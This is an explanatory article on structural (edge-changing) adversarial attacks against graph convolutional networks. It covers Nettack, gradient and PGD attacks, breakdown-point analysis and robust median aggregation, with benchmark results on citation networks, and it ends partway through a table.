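# Graph distortion attacks on graph convolutional networks and the bias they cause in predictions

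## How a graph convolutional network predicts, and what a structural attack changes

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). It classifies each node from a weighted average of the node's own data and its neighbours' data. People use GCNs on citation records, social networks, online shops and protein interactions because the links often carry information that the items alone lack. But anyone who can add or remove links can also skew the average, and therefore the prediction. Deliberately changing links in this way is called a structural attack, or graph distortion.

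*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. The researchers were concerned about these attacks because graph learning is most useful in places like the web, where spammers already add false information to social networks and fraudsters manipulate product reviews.

### Papers, citations and missing labels

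Most experiments in this field use a collection of scientific papers. Each paper is a node and each citation is an edge, whose direction researchers usually ignore. Each paper has a topic, which is its label, and a feature vector, which in the simplest case records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Somebody has to read a paper to label it, so the network gets labels for only a few. Semi-supervised node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from those few labels and all the features and edges.

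Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN and tested it on three citation networks that have been the standard benchmarks since. They trained the model on 20 labelled papers per topic.

| Network | Papers | Citation links | Topics | Features per paper | Labelled papers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
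| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 |

Cora's topics are branches of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. The largest topic has 818 papers, so a program that always guessed that topic would be right 30.2% of the time, according to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). The PubMed papers are all about diabetes. Citeseer's size varies slightly between publications, and *An efficient scheme based on graph centrality to select nodes for training* (2021) gives both 3,312 and 3,327 papers on the same page. Many attack studies use Cora ML, which is a different graph from Cora, so results on one do not apply to the other.

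These graphs are sparse. Papers have an average of about four links each in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer (twice the number of links divided by the number of papers). One false link is therefore a large share of a typical paper's links.

### The layer formula

A GCN consists of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW), with Â = D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2).

H is a table with one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer it is the feature table X. W is a matrix of weights learned in training, and multiplying by it turns each node's row into a new row of more useful features. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two papers share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so that its own features stay in the average. D is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of links, counting the link to itself. σ is a nonlinear function, usually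 ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Written out for a single node i, the formula is

h′ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) ),

where the sum runs over i and its neighbours and d is the number of links from D. Take a paper with three citation links, so that d = 4. Its own features get weight 1/4. A neighbour that also has three links gets 1/4 as well, while a much-cited neighbour with 99 links gets 1/√(4 × 100) = 1/20. The weights need not add up to exactly one, so "average" is a slightly loose word for this sum, but it is the usual one. Combining the neighbours' representations in this way is the aggregation step. Its weights depend only on how many links each paper has, and the text of the papers plays no part in them.

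The standard network stacks two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW₀) W₁).

After the first layer, a paper's row mixes its own words with those of its direct neighbours. The second layer averages those mixtures, so the row also includes words from neighbours of neighbours. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that k rounds of aggregation bring in information from up to k links away. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers. Softmax converts the final layer's scores into probabilities, one per topic.

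Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of error, on the labelled papers. Unlabelled papers also contribute, because Â mixes their words into the rows of labelled ones. A change of edges can do damage by altering the averages directly and, if it happens before training, by also altering the weights that all nodes share.

To measure what the links contribute, Kipf and Welling removed Â from the network, leaving a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper by its words alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the MLP's accuracy on Cora was 55.1%, compared with 81.5% for the GCN. The gap was similar on Citeseer (46.5% against 70.3%) and smaller on PubMed (71.4% against 79.0%).

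### Why averaging helps, and how it lets an attacker in

The gain comes largely from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. If a paper on reinforcement learning uses odd vocabulary, its neighbours are probably on the same topic, and their words help the network classify it. Homophily is usually measured as the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.81 for Cora, and *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* (2021) gives 0.79 for Cora ML and 0.74 for Citeseer.

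Ma and colleagues worked out when this pays in a simplified random graph with two classes. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p, and two nodes of different classes with probability q. Each node's features are its class mean plus random noise. Averaging brings in some neighbours of the wrong class, which pulls the two class means together until only a fraction |p − q|/(p + q) of their original distance is left. It also smooths the noise, whose spread shrinks by a factor of √d for a node with d neighbours. On balance averaging helps when √d · |p − q|/(p + q) is greater than 1, in other words when

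d > (p + q)²/(p − q)².

If same-class links are nine times as likely as cross-class links, the threshold is about 1.56, so a node with two neighbours benefits. (The paper gives 1.23, an arithmetical error that does not affect the argument.) The threshold rises to 4, roughly the average number of links per node in Cora, when same-class links are three times as likely, and to 9 when they are twice as likely. When p = q, no number of neighbours is enough.

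An attacker who adds cross-class links raises q, and the threshold rises with it. But I think the bigger problem is an unstated assumption.

The model treats a node's neighbours as independent random draws from a distribution that depends only on the node's class. Under that assumption, more neighbours mean less error because chance deviations cancel out. But an attacker can choose false neighbours that all come from the same wrong class, so their deviations add up.

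The layer formula doesn't guard against this, because it gives a false link the same weight as a genuine link to a paper with the same number of links. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) attributes the whole weakness to the aggregation step and recommends replacements, such as the median, that have a higher breakdown point (the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an average arbitrarily far).

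Cross-class links are not harmful in themselves, however. Ma and colleagues added them to Cora according to a fixed pattern, so that papers on a given topic always gained links to the same few other topics. The GCN's accuracy fell at first, then recovered to 86% when homophily was down to 0.25, which was higher than on the original graph. When they placed the new links at random instead, accuracy kept falling. A GCN therefore needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes to have different ones. This explains why it beats the MLP on some graphs with strong heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ in class, and loses to it on others. The recovery on Cora should not reassure a defender much, because the network in this experiment trained on the altered graph and could learn the new pattern, which a network that is already trained cannot do.

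According to the analysis in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), effective attacks on homophilous graphs like the citation networks mostly work by increasing heterophily. Changing the target's own links also does more damage than changing links further away. On heterophilous graphs, effective attacks instead make the graph more homophilous when both endpoints of the changed link have many links.

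### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Results from two papers are hard to compare unless their threat models match.

The budget limits how many edges the attacker may change. If A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, the condition is

Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ,

where the sum counts each pair of nodes once and Δ is the budget. Zügner and colleagues also let the attacker alter node features and count those changes against the same budget, but a purely structural attack leaves the features alone.

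A targeted attack tries to change the predictions for chosen nodes, often one at a time. Zügner and colleagues call it a direct attack if the attacker manipulates the target itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker controls only other nodes. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account that the fraudster does not control. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes at once.

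Budgets for global and targeted attacks are on very different scales. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues let global attackers change up to 15% of all edges, and targeted attackers up to 200% of the target's number of links. On Cora, a global budget of 5% would be 271 edges. A targeted budget of 100% on a paper with three links is three edges, a tiny change to the graph despite the higher percentage.

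Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph used for prediction after the network has trained on the clean graph, and the network's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Poisoning is harder to plan because every candidate change leads to different trained weights. Metattack, for example, handles this by computing gradients through the training process. Zügner and colleagues still consider poisoning more realistic for citation networks, where the papers to classify are already in the graph during training and the operator would retrain on whatever graph is there. Evasion fits better where new nodes arrive after training.

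*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, so they train a stand-in network, called a surrogate, and plan the attack on it. Using the resulting edges against the real network is called a transfer attack, and it often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses.

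A transfer attack can fail, though, simply because it was planned without considering the defence. If a defence deletes links between papers with few words in common, for example, an attack planned on an undefended GCN will use much of its budget on links that the defence deletes. An adaptive attack accounts for the defence from the start and chooses only links that would survive it. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried both kinds on seven published defences and found that most offered little or no improvement over an undefended GCN against adaptive attacks.

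Researchers differ on which attacker to assume. Mujkanovic and colleagues want the strongest possible attack, with full knowledge of the model, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness and a stronger one gives a tighter bound. Ngo and colleagues prefer the gray-box setting, in which neither side knows the other's methods, because they consider it closer to practice. Both positions are reasonable, but surviving a gray-box attack is only weak evidence that a defence would survive an attacker who has studied it.

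### How close a prediction is to flipping

The classification margin of a node is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class:

M = score(true class) − max score(other classes).

If a network gives a paper probabilities of 0.5 for its true topic, 0.3 for a second and 0.2 for a third, the margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If an attack changes these to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, the margin becomes 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. The margin shows how far a node has moved towards an error, while accuracy changes only when the margin changes sign.

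Attackers also try to reduce the margin. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that increasing cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises, does not always make an attack stronger. The average margin also has a flaw in global attacks, because the attacker can waste budget on making wrong predictions more wrong. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore use a version of the margin that flattens out for nodes far from the boundary.

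### When ignoring the links would be better

An MLP doesn't use edges, so changing them doesn't affect its predictions. This makes it the natural graph-blind baseline for structural attacks. If a GCN performs worse than the MLP, its operator would do better to ignore the graph.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, measured how soon this happens on Cora ML. They trained on 10% of the nodes and ran adaptive global attacks, with these accuracies in percent:

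| Share of edges the attacker may change | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The GCN loses half of its 20-point advantage over the MLP at an attack budget of 5%, and the two are equally accurate at around 15%. Targeted attacks are far more severe. With a budget of 20% of the target's links, which is one link for a paper with five, the GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes fell from 82.7% to 40.7%, compared with 72.6% for the MLP on the same nodes. With a budget of 100%, the GCN's accuracy was 2.7%.

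Mujkanovic and colleagues use the MLP as the baseline in their summary score for global attacks. They plot accuracy against attack budget and measure the area between this curve and the MLP's constant accuracy, up to the point where the two meet. On their scale, a perfect classifier scores 100% and the MLP scores 0%. They don't have to choose an arbitrary maximum budget, because discarding the graph is the better defence beyond the crossing point.

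The MLP's accuracy on Cora ML is 65.0% in one experiment but 77.1% in *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk*, so comparing a GCN's accuracy under attack with an MLP figure from another paper is not very informative. The comparison also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the features. An attacker who could change the words in the dataset's papers would reduce the MLP's accuracy too.

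### Two senses of "bias"

"Bias" has two meanings in the literature on these attacks, and neither is the additive constant in many neural networks' layers.

One is a shift in a node's representation. Hou and colleagues measure it by computing each node's aggregated features on the clean graph, fᵢ*, and on the attacked graph, fᵢ, and adding up the squared distances:

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − fᵢ*‖².

A shift like this does not necessarily cause errors. If a node starts with a large margin, its representation can move considerably before the predicted class changes.

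In the other sense, bias means that prediction errors fall systematically on one class or group of nodes. Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, caused this bias deliberately, for instance by adding links between nodes that differ in both class and subgroup. A few such links made the predictions significantly less fair without significantly reducing accuracy. Suppose a network makes 10 mistakes in each of two groups of 100 people. If an attack moves all 20 mistakes into one group, that group's error rate doubles and the other's drops to zero, while overall accuracy stays at 90%.

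## Why one false edge can flip a prediction

An attacker who may change only one edge has few enough options to try them all. Liang Chen and colleagues did this in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a standard two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, kept its weights fixed, and took every node in turn as the target. They added each link the target lacked and deleted each link it had, one at a time, and checked whether the target's predicted topic changed. On the largest connected part of Cora (2,485 papers), that comes to about 6.2 million trials. Most attacks use a shortcut that can miss the best edge, but this test is certain to find the best one among links that touch the target.

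The table gives the share of nodes whose prediction changed under at least one such edit.

| Network | Adding one edge | Deleting one edge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% | 79.57% |
| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% | 84.66% |

The last column equals the first, so wherever deleting an edge worked, adding some edge worked too. Even nodes that seemed safe changed class. One was a Cora paper with 12 links, where every paper within two links shared its topic.

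These figures include papers that the GCN had already misclassified, so they are not exact attack success rates. A false edge that corrected a mistake also counted as a success. This makes little difference to the figures for additions. The GCN's test accuracy in the same study was 86.6% on Cora and 71.2% on Citeseer. Even if every misclassified paper changed class, additions must still have flipped at least 76% of the correctly classified papers on Cora and 78% on Citeseer. The deletion figures are much less certain, since misclassified papers could account for nearly all of the changes.

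Real attackers can rarely test every edge on the network they are attacking. Ngo and colleagues found that single-edge attacks planned on a surrogate succeeded only 26% to 32% of the time on Cora.

### A target with three neighbours

One link can outweigh several. Suppose, for example, that each paper has a single feature, and the GCN predicts topic A if the aggregated value is positive and topic B if it is negative. The target and its three neighbours each have a feature value of +1 and d = 4, counting each paper's link to itself. Each of the four values gets a weight of 1/4, so the aggregated value is 1.0.

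The attacker now links the target to an isolated paper with the feature −3. The target's d rises to 5 and the isolated paper's rises from 1 to 2, which changes the weights:

- The target's own feature contributes 1/5 = 0.2.
- The three true neighbours contribute 3 × 1/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.671.
- The false neighbour contributes −3 × 1/√(5 × 2) ≈ −0.949.

The true nodes now contribute 0.871 and the total is −0.078, so the prediction changes to topic B even though four of the five inputs still point to topic A.

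The false edge flips the prediction only if the false neighbour's feature is extreme, below about −2.75. With a feature of −1, the total would be 0.871 − 0.316 = 0.555, and the prediction would not change.

The false neighbour also needs to have few links. In the example it has the largest weight of all five inputs because it had no genuine links. If it had one, its weight would fall to 1/√(5 × 3) ≈ 0.258 and the total would be 0.096, still positive. The GCN's weighting reduces the influence of much-cited papers but increases that of obscure ones, which makes obscure papers useful to an attacker.

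Replacing the weighted sum with the median would defeat this attack. The five values in order are −3, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the median is 1, and it would stay 1 however negative the false feature were. To flip the prediction, the attacker would need four false neighbours with the value −3, which would make the two middle values −3 and 1 and the median −1.

### The breakdown point

Chen and colleagues explain the GCN's weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of false inputs that can move the output arbitrarily far. Let N be the n true inputs to an aggregation function f, including the node itself, and let Ñ be a set of m false inputs that the attacker adds. Formally, the breakdown point is

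ε(f, N) = min { m/(n + m) : sup |f(N ∪ Ñ) − f(N)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all possible values of the m false inputs. The functions here treat each feature separately, so it is enough to consider one number per node.

For the weighted mean, a single false value x with positive weight w adds wx to a finite sum, so the output grows without limit as x does. The breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), or 1/5 in the example. No function can have a lower breakdown point, because an attack needs at least one false input.

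The median stays within the range of the true values as long as most inputs are true. When m = n, one of the two middle values can be false, so the median can be arbitrarily far from the true values. Its breakdown point is therefore n/(2n) = 1/2. No higher breakdown point is possible, because once half the inputs are false, their values alone can't be used to tell them from the true ones.

The trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the values at each end of the ordered list and averages the rest. If there are T values in total, true and false, it discards ⌊αT⌋ at each end, where the brackets mean rounding down. An attacker who puts all the false values at one end loses that many, and the next one enters the average. The breakdown point is therefore

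(⌊αT⌋ + 1)/T.

For example, with eight inputs and α = 1/4, the function drops the two smallest and two largest values and breaks down at three false inputs, a share of 3/8.

Other researchers have built smooth versions of such functions, which are easier to train. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) proposed the Soft Medoid, and *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proposed the Soft Median. Both functions have breakdown points of about 1/2.

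### False edges further away

The same reasoning applies to indirect attacks, in which the attacker does not change the target's own links. A false link to one of the target's neighbours distorts that neighbour's representation in the first layer, and the second layer then averages the distorted representation into the target's. Chen and colleagues describe this as a cascading failure.

Adding a second layer to the example shows how much weaker the indirect route is. The two-layer example leaves out the learned weights and ReLU, and assumes that all the other nearby papers also have the feature +1 and d = 4. The false paper still has the feature −3.

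| False edge | Target after one layer | Target after two layers | False feature needed to flip it after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| To the target | −0.08 | 0.26 | below −4.2 |
| To one neighbour | 0.97 | 0.73 | below −13.3 |

In the direct attack, the second layer makes the target's value positive again, because the true neighbours' own averages have hardly changed, so the attacker needs a more extreme false paper than in the one-layer example. The false feature must be about three times as extreme in an indirect attack as in a direct one.

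Both attacks have the same breakdown point despite this difference. An infinite value reaches the target by either route, so each attack succeeds with one edge.

### Real features have limits

No paper has an infinite feature. Cora's features are zeros and ones, and an attacker who changes only edges has to choose among existing papers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a sufficiently different neighbour is enough in practice. Their exhaustive test supports them for most nodes. However, about 20% of nodes on Cora and 15% on Citeseer withstood every possible added edge, even though the breakdown point, taken literally, implies that one edge can overturn any prediction.

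The weighted mean's breakdown point is also misleading for well-connected nodes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found experimentally in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that nodes with more neighbours are harder to attack, but the breakdown point, 1/(n + 1), falls as a node gains neighbours. By this measure, a paper with 100 links is more fragile than a paper with three.

A bound on the features gives a more realistic picture. Suppose no representation is larger than B in absolute value. A false neighbour v can then contribute at most

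B / √((d + 1)(dᵥ + 1))

to the target's sum, where d and dᵥ are the two nodes' link counts before the attack. Every paper in a connected graph has at least one genuine link, so dᵥ is at least 2. For a target with d = 4 the limit is about 0.26B, and for one with d = 99 it is about 0.06B. Whether a prediction flips depends on how this compares with the node's classification margin, which the breakdown point leaves out.

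Geisler and colleagues raised the same reservation a year before Chen and colleagues, writing that added edges are "of course, not unbounded". They use the breakdown point for worst-case analysis and supplement it with the maxbias curve, which gives the largest possible shift in the output for each share of false inputs. If a share ε of the inputs is false and lies at a distance R from the average of the true ones, an ordinary mean shifts by εR. This shift is infinite only if R is, and it is small when the false inputs resemble the true ones.

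Even with limited features, false neighbours can do a lot of damage. In one example from the same paper, they made up only about a quarter of the inputs but moved the GCN's output outside the region spanned by the true neighbours. So I think the breakdown point reveals a real weakness in averaging, but we can't use it to predict how many nodes will be misclassified as a result.

### Which false neighbours attackers choose

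When features are limited, the attacker's choice of neighbour matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared several attack methods and found that they all add edges more often than they remove them, and tend to link the target to papers with different words and a different topic.

In one case, Wu and colleagues let Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, change both edges and features around a paper with three links. Nettack removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 (the number of shared words divided by the number of words that either paper uses). It then added links to two papers that shared no words with the target, and left all the features alone. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that one edge brings in a neighbour's entire feature vector, while changing one word affects only one entry, a change the other neighbours can easily mask.

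They also tested whether the dissimilar neighbours caused the wrong predictions. After an attack on another paper, a GCN predicted the wrong topic with a confidence of 0.998. They then trained a second GCN on the same attacked graph, with a learned weight for each edge. This one predicted the right topic with a confidence of 0.912 and gave low weights to most of the links between papers with no words in common. The test covered only one paper, but the result led them to a simpler defence that deletes such links before training.

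Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, combined dissimilarity and link count into one score for a possible false link between target u and paper v:

noise(u, v) = dissimilarity(u, v) / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)).

They measured dissimilarity by comparing the topic probabilities that a surrogate GCN gave the two papers. Their simplest attack adds as many links as the target already has, choosing those with the highest scores. It succeeded on 74.7% of 1,000 random test papers in Cora, compared with 90.4% for Nettack, which calculates how each candidate link would affect the margin. The two ingredients of the worked example therefore account for much, but not all, of what makes a false link effective.

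In a stronger version of the attack, the chosen papers averaged 1.66 links on Cora, compared with 4.08 overall. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method shortlists candidates by a score that already favours papers with few links. Nettack has no such shortlist, but *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* found that it also tends to pick papers with few links.

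In that study, Nettack made 150 effective changes on Cora with a budget of one edge, and all but one were edge additions. All 121 effective changes on Citeseer and all 153 on PubMed were also additions.

Chen and colleagues explain this preference with the breakdown point, since removing a finite value can never make a sum infinite. The example shows a more concrete reason: deleting one of the target's three true links lowers the one-layer sum only from 1.0 to 0.91, and deleting all three couldn't make it negative, because every remaining value is positive. A deletion can change the sign only if some of the remaining inputs already have the opposite sign.

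An attacker also has far more links to choose from when adding than when deleting. A typical paper in Cora has about four links to delete but nearly 2,500 papers to link to. The most harmful single change would therefore probably be an addition, even if a typical addition did no more harm than a typical deletion.

### Median and trimmed mean in practice

If averaging is the problem, replacing it should help. Chen and colleagues built GCNs that aggregate with the median or the trimmed mean. They used Nettack to run evasion attacks on 1,000 random test papers per network, allowing one to five edge changes per attack.

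Their robustness score multiplies the accuracy at each budget by the budget and adds up the results, so the maximum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Dividing by 15 turns it into an average accuracy in which larger budgets count more:

| Network | Attack | GCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Direct | 13.7% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Cora | Indirect | 63.3% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Cora ML | Direct | 19.7% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
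| Cora ML | Indirect | 67.2% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Citeseer | Direct | 13.2% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | Indirect | 52.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| PubMed | Direct | 7.6% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| PubMed | Indirect | 60.8% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

The median roughly doubled or tripled accuracy under direct attack without lowering accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora, for example, clean accuracy was 87.0% with the median and 86.6% with the ordinary GCN. Because only the aggregation step changed, the improvement is good evidence that averaging causes part of the weakness. But the networks with the median still misclassified most of the directly attacked papers on this weighted measure.

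The median and the trimmed mean gave similar results because Chen and colleagues set α to 0.45, which makes the two functions identical for up to ten inputs. Most papers in these networks have fewer than ten inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder trimming.

Part of the remaining damage occurs because most papers have few links. A paper with one link has two true inputs, counting itself, so two false edges reach the breakdown point. A paper with four links reaches it at five false edges, the largest budget in the experiment.

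A median can also give the wrong answer before it breaks down. Suppose the true values are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so that one genuine neighbour points to topic B. Three false neighbours with the value −3 bring the median to −1, although the breakdown point is four. The output is still within the range of the true values, but the prediction is wrong. The breakdown point therefore overstates how robust the prediction is here, although it understates this for the weighted mean.

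The attacks in this experiment were also transfer attacks, because Chen and colleagues used Nettack's default settings, which plan the attack on a simplified GCN that averages neighbours' values rather than taking their median. An attacker who knew about the median would have little use for extreme neighbours, because a value slightly on the wrong side shifts the median as much as an extreme one. They could instead look for several ordinary papers on the same wrong topic, which are much easier to find.

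## Nettack and later attacks on a trained network

An attacker who can change only one edge can try every option, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of allowed changes grows. For one paper in Cora ML, a graph of 2,810 papers, there are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to change five of its edges. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, needs only about 14,000 trials to choose five changes because it selects one edge at a time and keeps each change.

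### How Nettack chooses edges

Nettack plans the attack on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores for all nodes are

S = Â²XW.

The attacker trains this surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps W fixed. Changing an edge doesn't affect XW, so it can change the target's scores only through the target's row of Â², which holds the weights of all papers within two links. Nettack updates this row with a short formula instead of recomputing it, so testing each change takes little compute.

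For each possible change, Nettack calculates

L = max S′(other classes) − S′(original class),

where S′ stands for the target's scores after the change. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive L means that the surrogate now misclassifies the target. Nettack makes the change with the highest L and repeats the search on the altered graph until it has spent the budget. It scores changes to the papers' words in the same way and picks whichever kind of change does more harm. This greedy search can miss a pair of edges that would only work together.

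Nettack is also designed to keep the graph plausible. In many real networks, the share of nodes with x links roughly follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to x^(−α). Nettack tests whether the link counts before and after the attack could come from the same power law, and it rejects any edge that raises the test statistic to about 0.004 or more. This limit is strict, since two random samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. But because the test covers the graph as a whole, it may miss a change such as one obscure paper gaining five links.

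A second rule allows Nettack to add a word to a paper only if the word often occurs alongside the paper's existing words. Without this rule, the attack added words like "david" to papers on neural networks.

### Results on fixed and retrained networks

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five random data splits, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 random ones. The budget was the target's number of links plus two. For attacks through neighbours, they let Nettack change only five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood.

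When Nettack could alter both edges and words, it needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a target. Edge changes reduced the margin more than word changes. The same changes transferred to an ordinary GCN with fixed weights, where direct attacks were highly successful and attacks through neighbours worked less reliably.

The paper gives exact success rates only for poisoning. Its table lists the percentage of targets that each network still classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

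| Network | Graph | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, through neighbours | Random links to other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora ML | 90 | 1 | 67 | 61 |
| GCN | Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 62 | 60 |
| GCN | PolBlogs | 93 | 6 | 86 | 36 |
| Column Network | Cora ML | 84 | 17 | 68 | 52 |
| Column Network | Citeseer | 76 | 20 | 54 | 52 |
| Column Network | PolBlogs | 92 | 47 | 62 | 56 |
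| DeepWalk | Cora ML | 82 | 2 | 59 | 46 |
| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 71 | 1 | 48 | 38 |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 63 | 6 | 91 | 30 |

These are all transfer attacks, because Nettack computed them on its linear surrogate. The Column Network is another graph neural network. DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges and ignores node features, so Nettack could change only edges in the DeepWalk tests, which makes them the clearest evidence here about structural attacks.

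In every row, random links from the target to nodes of other classes did more damage than a carefully planned attack through neighbours, so access to the target's own links mattered more than planning. Oddly, DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs rose from 63% to 91% under attack, and the paper does not explain why.

Targets with many links were only slightly harder to attack. After direct attacks, 0.3% of targets with one to five links were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with more than 100. However, the attacker was allowed more changes for targets with more links, so we can't tell from these figures how a few false edges would affect nodes with many links.

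The attacker doesn't need to see the whole graph. Direct attacks still did significant damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of the graph closest to the target. Attacks through neighbours needed about 75% of the graph.

Zügner and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that follows the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in an edge's weight. But adding an edge changes its weight from 0 to 1, and the gradient was often a poor estimate of the effect of this jump. Sometimes it had the wrong sign. On PolBlogs, the GCN still classified 41% of targets correctly after the gradient attack, compared with 6% after Nettack. The gap was smaller on Cora ML, at 3% compared with 1%.

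### Attacking many nodes at once

A global attack has a much larger search space. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and the attacker may change hundreds of them. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made gradients useful for this problem by allowing fractional edges during the search.

They give each pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1. If the pair has no link, s = 0.3 adds one with weight 0.3. If the pair already has a link, s = 0.3 reduces its weight to 0.7. The attack then changes all these numbers gradually, using a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

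1. Move every s a small step in the direction that makes the attack stronger, according to the gradient.
2. If the numbers now add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount from all of them and set any negative values to 0. Values above 1 become 1.
3. Repeat, typically for 200 rounds.
4. Treat each s as the probability of changing that edge, draw 20 random graphs, and keep the most damaging one that is within the budget.

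Suppose four candidate edges have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and the budget is 1. Subtracting 0.3 from each and setting negative results to 0 gives 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. A later gradient step can still raise the two weaker candidates above 0.

Xu and colleagues attacked a GCN with fixed weights, changing up to 5% of the edges. The table shows the error rates on 1,000 test papers.

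| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE (random removal of same-class links and addition of cross-class links) | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with a margin-based loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora, PGD caused 98 additional errors per 1,000 papers, compared with seven for DICE. Random cross-class links did a lot of damage in the Nettack experiment because they were all attached to one target, but they do little when scattered over the whole graph.

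Xu and colleagues also designed a version of the attack for networks that are retrained. It alternates between improving the attack and updating the network's weights. With a cross-entropy loss, it raised the error rate to 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer. They caution that the retrained weights may not have been optimal, which could account for some of the errors.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor objective

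An attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, but the number of errors has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a prediction flips. Attacks therefore maximise a smoother quantity. Many use cross-entropy, which for one node is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class.

Suppose a network sorts papers into two classes. It misclassifies one paper, giving the correct class a probability of 0.10, and an added edge could lower this to 0.05. It classifies another paper correctly, with a probability of 0.55, and a different edge could lower this to 0.45. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first edge, because it raises the cross-entropy by 0.69 and the second raises it by only 0.20. However, only the second edge would cause a new error.

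In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues attacked PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges. When the attack used cross-entropy as its loss, much of the budget went to papers that the GCN had already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same.

They compared several objectives, which differ in how strongly they push each kind of node:

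| Objective | Correct, large margin | Correct, small margin | Already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Weak | Medium | Strongest |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | Same for all correct nodes | Same for all correct nodes | None |
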